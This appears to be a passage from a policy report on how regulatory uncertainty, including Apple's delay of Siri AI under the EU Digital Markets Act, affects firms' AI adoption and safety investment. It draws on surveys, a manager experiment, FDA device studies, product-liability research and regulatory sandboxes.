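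Apple's dispute is about the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires "gatekeepers", large platforms designated by the Commission, to let rivals' products work with their platforms, among other things. Apple held back its first set of AI features, Apple Intelligence, from European iPhones in 2024, citing regulatory uncertainty under this law. The features reached American iPhones in October 2024 and European ones in March 2025, in an update that added French, German, Italian and Spanish. Apple might have waited for those languages anyway if it needed them to attract European customers.

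In June 2026 Apple announced a rebuilt assistant, Siri AI, and said it would not come to European iPhones and iPads with that year's software. Apple says in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* that EU regulators accepted none of its proposals for supporting other virtual assistants safely. According to Schwarzenbach's *Siri AI* (2026), Apple argues that the DMA could force it to open sensitive system functions to competitors and so weaken privacy and security.

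Apple still planned to offer Siri AI on European Macs and on its Vision Pro headset. The AI Act and data protection law apply to those devices too, so neither explains why Apple withheld it from iPhones and iPads. The Commission has designated the iPhone and iPad operating systems under the Digital Markets Act, but not those of the Mac and headset. Apple therefore knew which devices the Digital Markets Act covered, and the disagreement is over how much access that law requires.

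### Over-regulation or bargaining

Apple's supporters can argue that the missing products prove Europe regulates too much. The contrast between the iPhone and the Mac is good evidence that the Digital Markets Act affected Apple's decision. Withholding a main feature from customers who have paid for an expensive phone also harms the company, so Apple is less likely to be using the law as an empty excuse. Meta made a similar choice about a different product under a different law.

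Some critics see Apple's delay of Siri AI in the EU as a tactic. *Siri AI (nicht) in Europa* (Nicolas, 2026) says Apple used an unusually sharp press release to try to control the story early, and reports the view that Apple wanted to pressure the EU. *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (mobiFlip, 2026) calls the legal reason a pretext, arguing that Apple could have offered a version without certain extras, as Google does with Gemini. It suspects that Siri AI was unfinished, since even the test version lacked many languages. The Commission has published an account of the dispute that differs considerably from Apple's, according to *Siri AI en Europe* (Lefebvre, 2026). Apple also delayed Siri AI in China, citing other reasons (Mitchell, 2026, *Siri AI Delayed Indefinitely in the EU for iOS 27*).

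The Mac comparison cannot show whether Apple faced a real obstacle or withheld the product as a tactic, because a company that wanted to put pressure on the EU over the Digital Markets Act would also withhold it from exactly the devices that law covers. The comparison does count against the theory that the product was unfinished, though Apple may have had more work left on the phone version. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, and Virkkunen held a video call on 30 June that both sides called constructive. *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the launch was still blocked afterwards. These negotiations don't settle the question either, because a company would negotiate whether its legal problem was real or exaggerated to get better terms.

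Apple's proposals and the Commission's written replies would be the best evidence of whether the legal obstacle was real. If Apple offered rivals limited access with reasonable safeguards and the Commission refused, it was. If Apple offered them almost nothing, it was mostly defending an advantage over competing assistants. Even a real obstacle would not prove over-regulation, because the harm to European users from the delay has to be weighed against what they might gain from being able to choose another company's assistant.

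Neither side has shown that the delays made anyone safer. Apple says that opening its system would endanger users, but it has not published any test comparing the access it offered with the access the Commission wanted. Apple Intelligence arrived in Europe five months late with no announced safety changes, so Europeans may have gained little from that delay except that other people had already used the product.

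## What surveys and natural experiments show across many firms

Apple and Meta are unusual companies, and either may have withheld a product because of its own dispute with regulators. Surveys cover hundreds of ordinary firms, but they mostly record what managers think about regulation in general. Natural experiments, in which an outside event changes the law for some firms but not others, can show what a legal change caused. The most useful ones come from the medical device industry, where public records go back decades.

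### What managers report

The law firm Dentons surveyed 450 business leaders in the UK, Ireland and the Middle East, and 69% said they were delaying important AI investment decisions because they expected more regulation (Scottish Legal News, *AI investment trapped by regulatory uncertainty*). This answer is about future law rather than how a current product is classified, so even a bank that is certain its credit-scoring system is high-risk could give it.

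Regulation may also be only part of the reason for the delays. In the same survey, 63% of firms had no formal plan for AI, so at least 32% both blamed regulation and had no plan. Some of those firms would probably have put off the decision under any law.

Another law firm, Arthur Cox, came closer to measuring classification uncertainty in a survey of Irish companies. Law Society of Ireland's *Many firms ‘unclear on AI obligations’* (2025) reports that 25% of respondents did not know whether their use of AI might make them a "provider" under the AI Act. That figure measures doubt about a company's legal category, although the headline refers to obligations. Providers have stricter duties than "deployers", which use a system someone else built. Just over 60% of respondents called their company a deployer. The survey does not establish how many of them were right, or what the unsure 25% did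 next.

Two ITPro articles give more figures from companies that sell AI products and services. *UK firms are pulling ahead of EU competitors in the AI race* describes a survey of chief executives by the software company Dataiku, and *Regulatory uncertainty is holding back AI adoption* reports figures from Amazon Web Services (AWS).

| Sponsor | Respondents | What they reported | What was in doubt |
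|---|---|---|---|
| Dentons | 450 leaders in the UK, Ireland and the Middle East | 69% are delaying AI investment decisions | Future regulation |
| Arthur Cox, June 2025 | Managers and specialists at Irish companies | 25% are unsure whether they may be a provider | Classification |
| Dataiku, early 2025 | Chief executives in several countries | 32% have cancelled or abandoned AI projects | Regulation in general |
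| AWS, 2024 | European businesses | 21% call compliance and legal uncertainties a barrier | Regulation in general |

In Dataiku's survey, four in ten French chief executives said they had cancelled an AI project because of regulatory uncertainty, compared with a third in Germany and a fifth in the UK, which is outside the AI Act. Dataiku attributes the UK's lower share to its clearer rules. But British executives were also nearly five times as likely as German ones to have a formal plan for introducing AI, so the countries differed in more than their laws. The shares also depend partly on how many AI projects each executive has, since an executive with 20 is more likely to have cancelled at least one than an executive with two.

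According to AWS, businesses that see legal uncertainty as a barrier plan to invest 48% less in technology over three years than businesses that do not. The two groups may differ in size, industry and finances, so the gap does not show that uncertainty cut investment by half. The share citing the barrier rises from 21% to 45% among businesses that already use several AI technologies, which may have noticed the legal questions because they had adopted AI. Sasha Rubel, who leads AI policy at AWS, told ITPro that many customers ask what is in scope of the AI Act. Their question reflects uncertainty about classification, but Rubel did not quantify it.

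All four sponsors stand to gain from the finding that regulation confuses companies. The law firms sell advice about regulation, Dataiku sells tools for managing AI, and AWS earns more when companies adopt AI faster. These interests may have influenced which questions the sponsors asked and which results they publicised, though they don't make the answers false.

None of the reported results measures spending on safety. Arthur Cox asked respondents which areas would need the most resources to ensure compliance, and 19% chose data governance, 19% AI-specific controls, 16% risk management and 16% reporting. These percentages don't show how much firms would spend on each area. The question was also about compliance, although spending on controls and risk management would count as safety investment if it reduced harm.

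Interviews can show more about how uncertainty affects a decision. In *Stuck in translation*, a study of digital health, a project manager at a drug company said its compliance and legal staff held projects back because they had little experience of digital health and found the rules confusing. Participants described a "caution first" culture in such firms and thought it went too far. Their account fits the prediction that uncertainty can produce over-compliance, but people whose projects were delayed are not neutral judges of how much caution was necessary.

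### An experiment on more than a thousand managers

An experiment can separate the effect of regulation from other differences between firms. For *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?*, Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019) recruited American managers through an online survey company in August 2019. They kept 1,245 responses from managers in healthcare, retail and transport businesses with at least 50 employees.

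Each manager read a short text about AI and then answered questions about their company's plans. The control group's text raised concerns about safety, bias and privacy without mentioning law. The other four groups read about one of the following instead:

- the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a proposed general law on AI;
- the regulator for their own industry, such as the FDA for healthcare;
- existing law on negligence, employment and civil rights;
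- California's new privacy law.

The researchers assigned the texts at random, so differences between the groups' answers should come from the texts or from chance.

| Text | Planned use of AI | Share of AI budget for strategy | Importance of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed general law | Down 16% | Up 3 points | Up |
| Industry regulator | No clear change | Up 2.2 points | Up |
| Existing law | Down by slightly more than 16% | Up 2.7 points | Up |
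| Privacy law | Down, once the analysis adjusts for differences between managers and firms | No change | Up |

Managers planned to use AI in an average of 3.4 business processes, and the text about the general law reduced that by 0.55. Information about regulation made managers more concerned about safety and less keen to adopt AI. The published version, *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2024), concentrates on those two outcomes. Larsen describes them as a trade-off in *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*.

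The budget results are harder to interpret. Managers divided an imaginary AI budget among research, staff to run the systems, training, outside software, computing and data, and strategy. After reading about the general law, they moved three percentage points into strategy, mostly from training and outside software. This is modest evidence, because four texts and six budget lines make 24 comparisons, about one of which would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance.

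The budget in the experiment had no line for safety, so a manager who wanted more tests might have put the money under research, and one who wanted a safety engineer might have put it under staff. The experiment shows that managers rated safety as more important when they thought about regulation, but it doesn't show that they would have spent more on it.

The text about existing law comes closest to this report's subject, because it told managers about laws that already applied to them. Those managers cut their planned use of AI at least as much as the managers who read about a new law, even though their legal position had not changed. Lee and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty about how existing law governs AI. But the text also warned of liability for negligent or discriminatory uses, and a manager could fear that liability even when certain that the law applied. Separating the effect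 of uncertainty from the effect of that fear would have required telling one group that a law clearly covered its product and another that it might.

Firms with revenue below $10 million accounted for most of the fall in planned adoption. The Algorithmic Accountability Act would have applied only to companies with receipts of at least $50 million or personal data on more than a million consumers, so it probably would not have covered most of the small firms it discouraged. If their managers did not know about the thresholds, they were reacting to a mistaken classification of their firms. The researchers did not ask managers whether they thought the law would cover them.

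Lee and colleagues also recommend adapting rules to particular industries, since the texts about industry regulators had a smaller effect. That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the text for transport companies described a regulator that wanted to remove barriers to innovation, which gave them little reason to plan less adoption. The retail text described stricter oversight, and it reduced planned adoption by about as much as the other texts did.

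### Regulation and responsible AI staff

The experiment recorded what managers said they would do after reading a few paragraphs, whereas interview studies at AI companies cover work that has taken place. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 such studies published from 2019 to August 2025. "Responsible AI" is the industry's term for work on fairness, safety, privacy, transparency and similar concerns.

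In the earlier studies, staff often tested for bias only because one person pushed for it or a scandal had broken out. Since 2023, more staff have described established testing procedures and dedicated jobs. Regulation seems to have contributed. European practitioners were consistently more aware of these issues than others, and often said they had learned about them through EU data protection law. In one study, emerging rules often prompted companies' internal transparency audits.

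Deng and colleagues advise policymakers to use the "signaling power of anticipated regulation" to encourage companies to expand their responsible AI work. A responsible AI team could plausibly use a coming law to argue for a larger budget before anyone knows exactly which products it covers. If so, classification uncertainty would sometimes increase safety investment. But the review's evidence that regulation raises awareness is much better than its evidence on budgets.

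Practitioners ranked privacy first in all four studies that compared their priorities. Privacy law covers almost any company that handles personal data, so few can hope to fall outside it. That may partly explain the ranking, though privacy law has also been in force longer than AI law.

Even when companies know which laws apply, they may spend on compliance without investing much in safety. In finance, hiring and healthcare, where discrimination and privacy laws already apply, companies often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely gave it systematic support or expert staff.

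Only two of the 161 studies included a controlled experiment, while 106 used interviews. The review can therefore show that responsible AI work expanded as regulation approached, but not how much of that growth was due to regulation. Companies were also releasing far more capable products in those years and facing more questions from customers and critics, which could also explain some of the growth.

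### The first device of a new type

Economists have looked for causal evidence in medical devices, where the FDA keeps records of each application and approval. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, compared the first device of each new type with later ones. The first device spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in the approval process, which implies about 28 months for the first device and 21 for later ones.

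Stern found that technological novelty explained little of the delay, even though reviewers might need more time with unfamiliar technology, and that approval became faster once the FDA published objective guidelines. Stern's *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2014), a conference abstract of the same research, reports that approval times fell by about 40% for later applicants. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation* gives the reduction as 6.1 months, based on guidelines for nine devices, which implies a fall from about 15 months to about nine.

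The uncertainty in these cases was mostly about what companies had to do. The maker of a new heart implant knew that the device was high-risk but not which data the FDA would want, much as Woebot's maker did not know how to test a language model for the FDA. Classification still played a part. The FDA gives each type of device a product code, and a company whose device needs a new code has no earlier device to copy. According to FDAnews' *Regulatory uncertainty slows approvals of novel devices*, the lack of guidelines mattered particularly for these devices.

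Guidelines may be only part of the reason for the faster approvals. The FDA is more likely to write them once it understands a type of device, and its reviewers might have become faster by then anyway. Nine devices are also a small sample.

Stern also found that small firms were less likely to be pioneers, as one would expect if delay hurts them more. In the 2014 version, the share of financially constrained firms was 25% to 52% lower among pioneers than among followers. If the same happens with AI, uncertainty about a new category would leave it mostly to large companies. The study does not show whether large companies would take more care, because it measures approval times and not spending on device safety.

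### When the regulator changes a product's category

*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) comes closer to measuring safety. American law sorts medical devices into three classes. A Class III device generally needs full approval based on clinical evidence, while a Class II device usually needs only to resemble an existing one. In a survey of mostly young companies, these routes cost an average of $75 million and $24 million respectively. Most Class I devices need no review before sale. Rogers compared types of device that the FDA moved to a lower class with similar types that it did not move.

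Moving 12 device types from Class III to Class II more than doubled both patent applications and submissions of new devices. Serious injuries and deaths did not clearly change, although hospitalisations may have risen. More surprisingly, moving device types from Class II to Class I reduced reported hospitalisations by 61% to 71% relative to comparable devices and roughly doubled the chance that at least one patent filed in a year mentioned safety.

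Rogers attributes this mostly to liability. In the 1990s, a company could often use its compliance with the Class II rules as a defence when an injured patient sued. Moving to Class I removed the defence, so each injury was likely to cost the company more. Among larger companies, which had more to lose in court, the chance of at least one such safety patent rose by more than 150%. For a later group of devices, companies had already lost the defence before the FDA lowered the devices' class in 2015, and safety did not improve.

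This supports the economic models in which liability for accidents makes firms invest in safety whatever category they are in. It is also a reason for caution about safe harbours, because a rule that protects companies for following a checklist may reduce their reasons to do more.

The results do not justify taking new AI products out of a regulated category. The FDA had chosen device types with relatively low risks, and most had been in use for a long time. Rogers estimates that moving a device type from Class III to Class II reduces the share of serious events among reported problems only once the type is about 30 years old. For a move from Class II to Class I, the age is about 63 years. Today's chatbots are much younger than either age, and doctors and regulators knew far more about how a mature device could fail than anyone knows about a new model.

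Patents that mention safety are a useful but imperfect sign of safety investment. A company can improve its testing without inventing anything, and AI companies may keep a new safety method secret or publish it without a patent.

Companies knew their devices' class before and after each change, so Rogers was not studying classification uncertainty. But they often did not know whether or when the class would change. Makers of soft contact lenses, for example, waited nearly a decade for the FDA to lower the lenses' class. Patenting for the affected devices did not grow faster than patenting for comparable types in the ten years before a change, and it rose only after the announcement. Companies may have been waiting for the FDA's decision, or they may not have expected one. The later rise does not show which explanation is right, because the announcement both ended the uncertainty and reduced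 companies' regulatory duties.

### Suppliers that left the implant market

Uncertainty about liability can also drive companies out of a market. In *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2019) studied what happened after Vitek, a maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990. Injured patients could no longer collect from Vitek, so many sued DuPont, the large chemical company that had supplied the material. Makers of silicone faced similar lawsuits over breast implants.

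Suppliers then began to leave the whole implant market, including parts unrelated to jaws or breasts. In a 1993 letter that Galasso and Luo reproduce, DuPont told its customers about a change of policy and blamed the "unpredictable and excessive costs" of doing business with implant makers. Implants were a small part of these suppliers' sales, so they could leave without losing much.

Patenting of other implants fell by 36% relative to other medical devices. Worry among patients and doctors might explain some of that, so Galasso and Luo also compared American companies with foreign ones, which could buy more easily from foreign suppliers. The American companies' patenting fell more. The suppliers' own patenting on polymers did not fall.

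In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability as long as they did not help design or make the implants. Implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. The exemption drew a boundary between suppliers and manufacturers, and a chemical company could tell fairly easily which side it was on.

Galasso and Luo suggest that AI and robotics could see similar withdrawals, because large suppliers sell general-purpose inputs to many small firms that might go bankrupt. A developer that sells access to a language model is in roughly DuPont's position. It might refuse to serve makers of therapy apps if those apps bring in little revenue and a single lawsuit could be expensive. It would be harder to distinguish the supplier from the manufacturer, though, because the model itself writes what the patient reads.

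The study does not show that the suppliers' departure made patients less safe, since some of the missing implants might have failed. It also measures invention in general, not safety work specifically. Earlier studies, including one by the same economists, found that greater liability was associated on average with more research and patenting, partly because it encouraged safer designs. Findings also depend on the measure used. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo found that lawsuits reduced the number of new products in the affected device categories but did not slow patenting.

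### Regulatory sandboxes

Regulators can also try to reduce uncertainty firm by firm. In a regulatory sandbox, a company develops or tests a product under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with relaxed rules. Financial regulators have the most experience with sandboxes. In *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022) studied the UK's sandbox, the first and largest, and found evidence of positive externalities, or benefits to others besides the participating companies.

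In a master's thesis, Ojeda Plasencia (2023) found no significant effect of sandboxes on outside investment in European financial technology companies between 2013 and 2021. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because they concern different places and measures, and comparisons of whole countries can easily miss a small effect. Funding is also a poor guide to safety, since investors may like a sandbox company because the regulator has chosen it or because it can now launch sooner.

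AI sandboxes have focused on explaining the law. In autumn 2022, Sweden's privacy regulator, IMY, advised a project on AI in healthcare through a series of workshops over a few months, then published its reasoning so that others with the same question could use it. Norway's data protection authority runs a similar programme, which aims to help companies understand their duties, according to the OECD's *Regulatory Sandbox on AI* (2025). These descriptions cover what the regulators offer, not how companies respond, and a company that understands the law better may test its product more, test it less or stop developing it.

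The AI Act also provides for sandboxes in which companies can develop and test systems for a limited time under an agreed plan. Genicot (2025) points out that it is unclear which types of system they are for. Any provider that meets the selection criteria may apply, but a main aim is to help with compliance, which matters most to companies with duties under the Act. A company that doesn't know whether its system is high-risk may therefore not know whether the sandbox is meant for it, although it could benefit more than most.

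Deckenbrunnen and colleagues argue that regulators should not try to remove all doubt in advance. In their account, an unclear law forces developers, auditors and authorities to work out together what a requirement means for a real system. Officials collect these lessons, and the Commission can use them to improve the rules. If the Commission fixes the details too early, it may fix the wrong ones. They still regard legal certainty as the long-term aim, and accept uncertainty only within reasonable bounds. Lang, by contrast, argues that doubt is useful because it discourages marginal projects.

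Stern's results fit this argument, because the FDA eventually wrote guidelines that helped later applicants. But they also show that the burden of this learning fell on the pioneers, who had already waited an extra seven months. The argument also works less well for doubt about classification than for doubt about duties. A company that debates the meaning of "accuracy" with an auditor produces evidence that regulators can use, but they get none from a company that quietly decides it is exempt or drops the product. Sandboxes could help if they accepted companies that were unsure of their category and published the answers.

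### The study that is missing

A direct test would change how sure companies are of their category without changing their duties. A regulator could offer free rulings to companies that are unsure whether their product is high-risk. It would classify all the products at once, tell a randomly chosen half of the companies their result immediately, and tell the rest after six months. It would also promise not to penalise any company for misclassification during those six months.

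Researchers could then compare covered companies that know they are covered with those that do not know it yet. The same comparison among companies that are not covered matters just as much, because some might cancel tests they would otherwise have run once they learn they are exempt.

The researchers would need to record staff time and computing used to find and reduce harm separately from time spent on legal documents. They would also need to count the serious faults each company found and fixed, since a larger budget does not guarantee a safer product. Ideally, they would follow users after release, though six months is probably too short to observe rare injuries.

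Such a study would have to be fairly large. Suppose companies spend an average of 10% of their development budget on safety, with a standard deviation of eight percentage points. The study would need about 250 companies in each of its four groups, or 1,000 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of two percentage points. It would need only about 63 per group to detect a difference of four points. It would still miss companies that never ask for a ruling, and those may be the ones that neglect safety most.

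The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 offer a cheaper natural experiment. They clearly classify some hiring tools, such as software that ranks candidates, but leave the classification of others unclear. Researchers could compare the makers of both kinds before and after the draft, using job advertisements for safety staff, records of software changes and, if the companies agreed, internal budgets. The EU's postponement of the high-risk rules affected both groups, so it would distort this comparison less than it would distort a study of one group. But makers of tools that the draft clearly classifies as high-risk also gain a clear set of duties, so researchers would have to study newly exempt tools separately.

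Neither design would work for frontier developers, because there are too few of them to divide into groups. The best evidence about them would be internal records from before and after a model's legal status became clear, showing which tests the company added, cancelled or postponed and the reasons staff gave at the time.
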